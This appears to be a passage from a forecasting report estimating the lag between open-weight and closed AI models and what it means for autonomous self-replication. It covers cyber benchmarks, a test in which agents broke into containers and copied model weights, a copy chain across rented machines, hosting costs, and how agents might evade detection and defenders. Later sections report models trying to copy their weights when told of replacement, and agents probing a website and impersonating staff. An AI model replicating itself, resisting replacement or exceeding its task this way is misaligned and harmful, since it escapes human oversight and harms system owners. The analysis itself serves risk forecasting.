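The public and private tests also differ in what they measure. All three reasoning benchmarks in the collection were private, so some of the extra lag on private tests could come from weaker reasoning rather than from tuning for public tests. Weaker reasoning would still matter to a forecaster, but for a different reason. The researchers speculate that developers also train on tasks resembling the private tests, and that the lag on real work is longer still. The private figure is probably closer than the public one to the lag on tasks the models weren't trained for, and a runaway agent would presumably face such a task in earning enough money to support itself.

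### Converting a ratio of time horizons into months

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time-horizon measurements and found that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Analysts often report such results as a ratio, such as closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. A forecaster can convert the ratio into a lag if time horizons grow exponentially.

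Suppose the closed time horizon doubles every d months and is now r times the open-weight one. One doubling time ago, the closed horizon was half its present length, and L months ago it was shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d). The lag is the value of L at which the closed horizon was as long as the open-weight horizon is today. That happens when 2^(L/d) = r, so:

L = d × log₂(r)

Mozilla gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and a ratio of 1.74. The base-2 logarithm of 1.74 is 0.80, so the lag is 5.5 × 0.80, or 4.4 months. This confirms that the formula is consistent with Mozilla's numbers, but it is not independent evidence for the lag, because Mozilla calculated the ratio from the lag. Mozilla also describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

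The formula must use the closed models' doubling time, because it measures how long ago closed models had the horizon that open-weight models have now. Using Mozilla's doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months, gives 3.1 months, which is how long open-weight models would need to reach today's closed horizon if they kept up their own pace. Each further step up in the ratio adds less to the lag. A ratio of two means a lag of one closed doubling time, or 5.5 months, while three means 8.7 months and four means 11.

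The ECI provides a rough cross-check. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Mozilla reports a gap of 5 ECI points on September 1, 2026, which by this rule is about one doubling, or 5.5 months. The 8-point gap from May would convert to almost nine months, longer than either of Epoch's own figures for that period, so the rule is too imprecise to determine whether the lag is four months or six.

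### Closed models that nobody outside can use

All of these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI gives this as a second reason why its figure may be too low, because unreleased models have too few public results to be included in the index.

The delay between training a model and releasing it can be as long as the lag itself. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also consider Anthropic's more recent Mythos model. If its training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. They argue that such delays are not new and so do not explain why open-weight models have been catching up faster. That is a fair point about the trend, but it does not make the lag at any given time shorter.

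Open-weight developers also hold models back for a while, but the lag that matters for replication already includes their delay, because nobody can download a model before its release. A forecaster needs to add the closed developer's delay only when counting from the day the closed model was ready inside the company. In the Mythos example that delay was 114 days, which would turn a lag of four months after public release into one of nearly eight.

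### A range for late 2026

The main estimates from 2026 compare as follows.

| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | Its own benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, spring | Thresholds on public tests | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, spring | Thresholds on private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May | ECI, daily average, near-ties count as level | 4 months |
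| Epoch AI, May | ECI, daily average, higher estimated score required | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Tests of agents, time to match the era's first closed models | 4.8–6 months |
| Mozilla, September | Fit to METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

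Counted from the public release of a closed model, a lag of three to eight months is defensible for late 2026.

Raschka found a lag of roughly three months for the best open-weight model in December. To use that figure, a forecaster has to assume that scores on a mostly public set of tests are as reliable for open-weight models as for closed ones, and that replication requires a level of ability close to the one a new open-weight model reaches. A forecaster could use the even shorter lag of 64 days at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release only if the second assumption held almost exactly.

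Eight months is the low end of the private-test result and also CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Using eight months as the current estimate means assuming that private tests are the better guide to unfamiliar work and that the lag on them has hardly shrunk since the spring. The second assumption is doubtful, because Moonshot has released two much stronger models since then. In the spring, the lag on private tests was nearly twice the lag on public ones. If that is still true, Raschka's figure of three months on public tests would imply a lag of a little under six months on private ones.

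About six months therefore looks like the best single figure. It matches Epoch's stricter calculation and the average over the levels that Kimi K3 reached, though both come from the same index and partly share its errors. The range applies to the largest open-weight models, which need a server with several GPUs. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, so an agent confined to ordinary home computers could be further behind.

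The range becomes roughly seven to twelve months if we count from the day the closed model was ready inside the company and use the 114 days from the Mythos example.

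## How far behind are they in the skills replication needs?

A general lag of about six months averages over many kinds of work, including some, such as competition mathematics, that hardly matter to an agent trying to copy itself. Cyber skills matter more, because an agent that can break into computers does not have to pay for them. In 2026, the best open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones on short hacking tasks and about seven months or more behind on long attacks. The lag on long attacks is more relevant to replication, because an agent that has to keep itself going faces long tasks.

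### Short hacking tasks

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of the cyber skills of open-weight and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and finding flaws in software. The tasks range from the 18 easiest, which need a technical background but little security experience, to the eight hardest, which need at least ten years of experience.

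GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though eight tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions about the hardest level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests.

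The US government's testers reached the same result with different benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have exaggerated the lag, as may have happened on some private tests. On CAISI's measure of overall ability, GLM-5.2 only matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills.

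AISI warned that matching February's closed models does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps closed models made next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved on earlier models by some of the largest margins AISI has seen. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

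### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's cyber index

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to the April models. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the company announced the model on August 14 and built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from later training.

Epoch AI has combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model builds working attacks. The scores below are from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

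| Model | Kind | Released | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch got its figure of six to seven months by counting back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. A forecast needs the lag at release. GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.4, which came out about five months before it, and nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which came out about four months before it. Its lag at release was therefore four to five months, in line with the results for GLM-5.2. Measuring at release also removes most of the apparent conflict between Epoch's figures of six to seven months for cyber skills and four months for general ability. Mantell and Stewart add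 that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which they call the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for holding such models back. Epoch's scores support the comparison, though GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower.

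Memorised answers may inflate some of these results. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Memorised code makes the measured lag too short only if open-weight models rely on it more than closed ones do, and nobody has shown that they do.

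### Long attacks

AISI also tests whether a model can complete a long attack on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On this network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on the long attack, compared with five on the short tasks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but it reports broadly similar results on the others.

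Kimi K3 later did better, reaching step 17 on average in a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. To convert this large score gap into a lag, we would need to know when a closed model first averaged 17 steps.

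Irregular's tests suggest a lag of similar length or longer. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, which the company called the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen closed models show this kind of ability with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. That gap is roughly how long open-weight models took to show the ability at all. The lag at GLM-5.3's level could be shorter, because GPT-5.2 may have completed fewer scenarios.

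### Why longer tasks may show a longer lag

Errors add up over long tasks, which explains a larger score gap but not a longer lag. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 98% of the time and an open-weight model 95% of the time. On a 32-step task where any mistake causes failure, the closed model succeeds in 0.98^32, or 52%, of its attempts and the open-weight model in 0.95^32, or 19%. The gap grows from three percentage points to 33. But once an open-weight model gets 98% of single steps right, it also completes 52% of the long tasks, so it catches up on both at the same time.

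The lag grows on long tasks only if they need a skill in which open-weight models are further behind. One such skill may be keeping track of a lot of earlier work, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at finding facts in a very long text. Another may be noticing that an approach has failed and trying a different one.

Long tasks can have the same effect because they combine skills. Suppose an attack needs five skills, and closed models acquire all five in January. Open-weight models acquire four of them in April and the fifth in September. A test that scores the skills separately and averages the results gives a lag of four months. On a task that needs all five, the lag is eight months, because open-weight models can't complete it until September. AISI's short tasks resemble the test of separate skills, and its simulated networks resemble the task that needs all five.

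GLM-5.2's progress on the simulated network fits this pattern. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If it had been a little worse at everything, it would probably have fallen behind gradually. AISI cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Only trouble sustaining a plan would lengthen the lag on all long tasks, including those unrelated to hacking.

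Autonomous replication also needs several skills at once, so the lag for replication is probably closer to the lag in the agent's weakest necessary skill than to the average lag across those skills.

### Tests of copying before 2026

Researchers have also tested replication directly. In RepliBench, AISI's set of separately scored component tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups with ten attempts at each task. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that measured success on replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

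In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. A person who launches an agent on purpose can give it that access by renting the machine. An open-weight model was therefore good enough for copying alone by 2025, so a forecaster no longer needs to add a lag for that skill.

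### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research reported what they believe is the first test in which an agent had to break into another machine and then copy itself there.

Most runs used two containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like separate machines. The agent worked in one, and the second ran a web application that the researchers had built with a single security flaw. They gave the agent one written instruction, which was to take control of the second container, obtain its login details and set up a copy of the model and harness there. They did not reveal the flaw, and nobody helped the agent after it started.

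The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying. The copying milestones were finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, even if it did not attack anything itself.

The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models have no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had stored on the starting machine. The results for Claude and GPT therefore show how well a closed model can install another developer's open-weight model on a machine it has broken into. They do not show that Claude or GPT can replicate itself, and every copy they made would have had only Qwen's abilities.

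The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. The 95% intervals are calculated from the numbers of runs, with the method Air and colleagues used for their chart.

| Model | Kind | Runs | Took control of target | Working copies | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 25 | 36% | 0 | 0% (0–13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 64% | 9 | 19% (10–33%) |
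| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 31 | 81% | 4 | 13% (5–29%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 58% | 16 | 33% (22–47%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 100% | 2 | 6% (2–18%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 100% | 6 | 16% (8–31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 97% | 29 | 81% (65–90%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 96% | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 85 | 91% | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |
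| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 94% | 12 | 33% (20–50%) |

The closed models, even the oldest, nearly always broke in, but they usually failed at copying. GPT-5 transferred the weights in 20 of 47 runs but never got the copy to start. The open-weight models broke in less often but did comparatively well afterwards. Once it had control of the target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 57% of runs (16 of 28), compared with 35% (12 of 34) for GPT-5.4.

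The lag therefore differs between the two halves of the task. At breaking in, none of the open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4, which took control in all 36 runs in this test, even though they were released about a year after it. At copying, the open-weight models were close to the newest closed models or ahead of them. The breaking-in result may be partly specific to one target, since Qwen3.5-122B took control of other targets in 94% and 96% of runs.

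Some copies of Qwen3.5-122B went on to copy themselves. The researchers ran the test again on new targets, starting from successful copies, and the success rate was 9% in the second round and 6% in the third. In a separate experiment, they rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and launched Qwen3.6-27B once. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next, before the researchers stopped it.

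An agent with a low success rate may still spread, because it can try again. At a 19% success rate, it needs about five attempts for each working copy, and at 6% about sixteen. The number of suitable machines it can find may matter more than its success rate on each one.

### The lag these rates imply

We can roughly estimate the lag from Air and colleagues' results, although they do not calculate it themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in 16%. If we treat the two as level, the lag is the time between their releases. Air and colleagues give release dates only for the closed models, but if Alibaba released Qwen3.5-122B in late February 2026, the lag is about three months. It is at most about five and a half months, because Qwen3.5-122B was already public when they published their results on May 7.

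Qwen3.6-27B provides another estimate of the lag. It had a success rate of 33% and was public by May 7. Opus 4.6 was the first closed model in the test to reach that rate, in February 2026, so the lag at that level was at most about three months. No open-weight model came close to Opus 4.6's 81%, so the lag at that level was still growing.

Three months is at the short end of the general range, and the evidence for it is weak because the samples are small. The interval for Qwen3.5-122B overlaps with that for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. If those two models are actually equally good, the lag is nine months. If Opus 4.5 is slightly worse than Qwen3.5-122B, Opus 4.6 was the first closed model to reach Qwen's level, and the lag is only a few weeks.

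The result also depends on a single milestone, whether the copy answers requests. Opus 4.5 started a copy in 26 runs (70%), but 20 of those copies failed to answer requests, so it succeeded in only 16% of runs. A small change to the set-up might have fixed this and put Opus 4.5 far ahead of both Qwen models. If starting a copy counted as a success, Opus 4.5 would replace Opus 4.6 as the first closed model to pass Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, and the upper limit on the lag at that level would rise from three months to five and a half.

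The two groups of models also did slightly different tasks. The open-weight models ran in ready-made harnesses and split the work between two agents, one to break in and one to copy. This kept each agent from running out of room for its notes, but it also made Qwen3.5-122B fail in half of the 30 runs in which it took control, because the second agent never started. The closed models worked as single agents in a simpler harness. It is unclear which group had the advantage overall, but Qwen3.6-27B certainly had an easier copying task. It moved a much smaller model that runs on one GPU, while GPT-5.4 had to install Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two GPUs.

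Leaving out refusals makes sense for forecasting a deliberate launch, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals. But the remaining runs may not be comparable. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, while Opus 4 never refused. The researchers described the task in different ways, for example as a competition or a safety test, and the wordings a model didn't refuse may also have made the task easier or harder for it.

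The test could also have made the lag look too long. Air and colleagues used fairly small open-weight models that would fit on one or two GPUs. By the time they published, Kimi K2.6 was available and led the open-weight models on Epoch's index. A larger model might have succeeded more often, though it would also have been harder to move. The researchers did not train any model for the task or adapt the harnesses to it, and doing either could have raised the success rates.

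One comparison holds despite these problems because the difference is so large. GPT-5 made no working copy in 47 runs, while a much smaller open-weight model that was public within nine months made 16 in 48 runs. The intervals for these two rates are far apart. A lag of more than about nine months is therefore unlikely for the copying half of the task, but the comparison does not show whether the lag is three months or six.

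### How far the test is from the real world

The targets in this test were easy because each had one simple flaw, had nothing to detect or slow an intruder, and kept its login details where an agent that got in could read them. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely leave login details exposed like this, so an attacker would usually need further steps to control the machine. AISI and CAISI give a similar warning about their simulated network, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its designers built in.

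Defences can affect the lag as well as the success rates. If they add steps that an agent has to get right, they make the attack longer, and open-weight models have trailed most on longer attacks. A three-month lag on an undefended target could become a seven-month lag on a defended one.

The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find one itself, and only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues did not test this step, but they think finding a suitable server that is both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to real-world replication.

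Newer open-weight models can attack real software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The targets in the Palisade test were therefore much easier than those open-weight models could handle five months later. But Firefox runs mainly on personal computers, and an agent would need servers with GPUs to host a large model. The Firefox attacks do not show that an agent can find and take over such servers.

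### Earning money and staying in operation

An agent that rents its machines doesn't have to break into any, but it does have to earn the money to pay for them. None of the tests by Air and colleagues, AISI or CAISI compares how well open-weight and closed models earn money over weeks or months. Tests of ordinary paid work are the nearest substitute, and open-weight models do poorly on several of them.

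Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and one attempt per task, with no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with that work. An agent that sells honest work to pay its bills would need to do at least this kind of task well enough to keep customers.

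CAISI found a similar weakness in programming. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. It also scored well below Opus 4.6, which it had matched in cyber skills, so its lag on this test was more than four months. The gap was much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The general estimates show the same difference between public and private tests.

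An agent could also earn money by crime, and hacking skill would then help it more than skill at office work. That would favour open-weight models, which by CAISI's measures lag less in hacking than in programming. But an agent that steals or extorts money must also receive it, hide where it came from and spend it on machines without a supplier closing the account, and CAISI's hacking tests don't cover those steps.

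Staying in operation is even harder to assess. AISI's longest published comparison covers an attack that would take a human about 20 hours, and the Palisade chain ran for less than three hours. An uncontrolled system would have to keep running for months while software changes, accounts close and machines become unavailable. If the lag does grow with task length, it could be longer for this skill than in any test so far.

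Six months remains a reasonable central estimate of the lag for forecasting replication, but the upper part of the range of three to eight months deserves more weight than the lower part. The short lags come from brief hacking tasks and from copying, which an open-weight model could already do in 2025. Longer tasks still hold agents back, and on these open-weight models have trailed closed models by seven months or more, or nobody has compared the two.

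## What else delays a self-running system after a capable release?

When a developer publishes capable weights, no uncontrolled system is running yet. Somebody has to launch one, unless an agent starts copying itself without being asked. The system also needs computers that it can pay for or seize, and it has to survive attempts to remove it. The release-to-event delay is the time these steps take. Some steps can overlap, since one person can build a harness while waiting for cheaper hardware, so the delay depends more on the slowest step than on the sum of them all.

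### The monthly bill

A model has to fit into the memory of the GPUs that run it, which sets a minimum price for each copy. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself in a third of their runs, on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory that rented for $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026. Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026). Operators can compress a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, though this usually lowers its quality. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Holding them takes at least eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, and more in practice, because the text the model is working on also takes up memory. Three standard servers with eight of these GPUs each would be enough.

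The H100 is a faster GPU that also has 80 gigabytes of memory. In mid-October 2026 it averaged $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Cards with 24 gigabytes cost much less. On December 3 the price-comparison site *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed them from $0.16 to $0.27 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B fits on one of these cards at four bits per parameter.

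A month has about 730 hours, so the cost of one copy is:

monthly cost = number of GPUs × price per GPU-hour × 730

| Model | Hardware | Cost per month | Income needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, four bits | One 24 GB card | $120–200 | $4–6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $730–1,460 | $24–48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | $4,000–5,200 | $130–170 |
| Kimi K3, four bits | 18 H100s | $36,000–46,000 | $1,200–1,500 |
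| Kimi K3, four bits | 24 H100s | $48,000–62,000 | $1,600–2,000 |

Someone with $5,000 could run Qwen3.6-27B on an A100 for three to seven months, long enough for it to look for a way to earn money. The same money would run Kimi K3 for about four days. The cost of running a large model therefore rules out most of the people who might be reckless enough to launch one.

Chip rental prices may be falling. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia's chips. The price-comparison site also listed a 192-gigabyte AMD chip at $0.50 an hour, 79% below its median price. Eight of these could hold Kimi K3 and would cost about $2,900 a month at that price, or about $14,000 at the median. But the listing was for a single chip, and eight chips in different places could not run one model at a useful speed.

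### Earning enough to pay it

An agent that only breaks even cannot pay for copies of itself. To cover a copy's first month of rent from one month's income, an agent has to earn twice its own costs.

Running a large model looks less impractical when several agents share the hardware, because a server can answer many requests at once. If 50 agents shared 18 H100s, each would have to earn only $24 to $30 a day, about what a single agent running on a cheap A100 would need. However, they would need 50 sources of income, and one unpaid bill would stop them all.

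It is unclear whether open-weight models can earn such sums. Cloutier and colleagues judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Customers pay for this work, but they also choose the tasks, check the results and correct mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two closed models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, fell short of its standard for employees.

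Competition is another problem for an agent that works honestly. Anyone can rent the same open-weight model from a hosting company, which charges little because many customers share its hardware. An agent selling the same model's work has to match that price while paying for its own GPUs. It would need an advantage such as an unusually good harness, or customers who don't know they could do the job themselves. Fraud and theft avoid this competition, but they give people a reason to find the agent.

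An agent could also pay a hosting company only for the requests it sends. Using Kimi K3 this way would cost a small fraction of the figures in the table, which are for an agent that runs the model itself.

### The second lag

If an agent needs a model as capable as Kimi K3 to support itself, most people who want to launch one will have to wait until a much smaller model is equally capable. This wait is a second lag, between the best open-weight model and the best one that is cheap to host. It causes no delay if a model like Qwen3.6-27B is already capable enough, but the evidence for that comes from copying between undefended machines, not from months of self-support.

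In its latest estimate of this lag, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on one top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG's research lab released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's closed model o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch warns that the lag on real work may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

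The 6 to 12 months start from the closed frontier, so they already include the open-weight lag. A forecaster who adds them to a six-month open-weight lag counts some months twice. Epoch put the open-weight lag at about three months up to October 2025, which leaves three to nine months for the second lag. But no open-weight model was as large as Kimi K3 at the time, and the gap between the best model and the best small one may have grown since.

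According to Mozilla's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026, while the best model that fits on one GPU scored 37. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model that could run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 points in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, or about 1.5 points a month. If one-GPU models improved at that pace, they would need roughly nine months to reach GLM-5.2's score.

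The laptop's model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was only four points behind GLM-5.2, or less than three months at the same pace. Two rented H100s have more memory than the laptop, so a launcher who can pay $4,000 to $5,200 a month may face a much shorter second lag than one who can afford only a single GPU. However, the laptop ran a heavily compressed version of the model, with many of its weights cut to about two bits, which may make it worse at long tasks.

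Other estimates are longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) predicted that a model in GLM-5.2's class would fit on one RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, less than half as much as an A100, in roughly 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At those rates, the monthly cost of Kimi K3's abilities would fall from $36,000 to $1,460, a factor of 25, in 17 months to two years. But the study measured what customers pay to run a benchmark. That price can fall through competition or faster chips while the model still needs the same amount of memory, so it is a loose guide to the cost of hosting a whole copy.

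A reasonable estimate of the second lag is nine months for a model running on one data-centre GPU and about three months for a model running on two. Both estimates are rough, and a lag of 18 months is plausible for a model running on a gaming card.

### The defenders' lead

An agent that breaks into computers instead of renting them doesn't have to pay, but it must get past defenders who can use better models than its own. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the defenders' lead at six to seven months in October 2026. The shorter lag at release is the wrong measure here because defenders can use the newest closed model on the day of an attack.

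Defenders can use this time to find and fix flaws, so the skill an agent needs may rise while open-weight models are catching up. Suppose the lag is L months, and defences raise the required skill at a fraction f of the speed at which open-weight models improve. After t months, open-weight models have made t − L months of progress beyond the level they had to reach at the start, and the requirement has risen by f × t months' worth. The two are equal when:

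t = L / (1 − f)

With a lag of six months, open-weight models become capable enough after eight months if defences improve a quarter as fast as the models do, and after twelve months if defences improve half as fast. If defences improve as fast as the models, open-weight models never catch up.

Estimates of f should be based on the weakest computers rather than the average one, because an agent can choose its targets, and the weakest may hardly improve at all. Patching is slow even for well-run software, which is why GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks worked in Epoch AI's test. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so when defenders use strong models to fix more flaws, machines that nobody updates become easier to attack. The defenders' lead probably protects well-maintained networks but does little for neglected ones.

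However, neglected machines with suitable GPUs are scarce, and an agent would have to compete for them with human criminals. Criminals can also make money from GPUs and can run larger models on rented clusters, so they are likely to reach many of these machines first and may lock out later intruders. As attacks become more common, owners also have more reason to guard hardware they used to leave idle.

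Once an agent has broken into a system, defenders have to notice it. Air and colleagues list the signs to look for, including very large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, newly started model servers and network scanning. Most of these signs also appear in normal operations at companies that work with AI, and the agents in the tests moved their files in several ways. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. According to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant, companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. At an hour per step, a chain of copies could pass through 240 machines in that time if it never failed and always found another target. Real chains would fail often, and the 10-day figure mostly covers human intruders from before defenders had today's models.

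There is little sign so far that attackers are overwhelming ordinary defences. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls it ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence about replication, because the polls covered people's own experience, not servers, and GLM-5.3 had been out for only a few weeks by September.

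People will try harder to remove an agent that causes more trouble. Governments, cloud companies and security firms would work together to stop a worm that shut down hospitals, but almost nobody would hunt for an agent that rents one GPU under a false name and earns money from small online jobs or minor scams. Patching wouldn't stop such an agent, because it doesn't break into other computers. It could run for months before anyone noticed, so the first uncontrolled system may be found well after it starts. It would also be hard to classify, because nobody would know whether people could reliably switch it off until they tried.

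The defenders' lead therefore delays a worm that steals computing power more than it delays an agent that pays for it. The hosting bill is the larger obstacle for the paying agent.

### Who or what starts it

A person could launch a replicating agent almost immediately, because the models that completed the hack-and-copy test are all public and the harnesses for the open-weight ones are open-source. Air and colleagues see several uses for such agents, including spying, evading sanctions and keeping access to a hacked network while its owners try to clean it. Self-spreading malware is already common, so some people accept the risk of releasing software they may not be able to recall.

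But most of those uses require an agent that its launcher controls, so an uncontrolled one is more likely to come from enthusiasts such as the creator of Automaton. They may have less money and skill. If so, they need a cheap model that works without much help, and the second lag affects them most.

Most of the evidence that a model would start replicating by itself comes from staged situations. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to software that manages a cluster of servers. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to late 2025.

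Agents have since gone beyond their instructions outside such staged tests. They attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in three incidents in October, agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI reports that they reached no private data and mentions no attempt by the agents to copy themselves. These cases make it more plausible that an agent would break into a computer to finish a task. They are weaker evidence that one would keep copying itself for months, because an agent pursuing a task has no obvious reason to continue once the task is over.

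Air and colleagues think that current systems may not yet have a lasting drive to replicate. This could change as developers train models for longer tasks. They argue that an agent with a distant goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and controls more resources, so training may reward self-preservation without anyone intending it.

A closed agent with such a drive could install an open-weight model elsewhere, as Claude and GPT models did in the Palisade test when researchers told them to. The copies would run on open weights, but a stronger model would have done the difficult setup, which could shorten the delay. For now, the evidence suggests that a deliberate launch is more likely to come first.

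Identity and payment checks somewhat delay a self-running system whether or not someone launches it deliberately. The delay is shorter for a deliberate launch, because a person can open the accounts before handing them to the system.

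## Will the lag stay the same?

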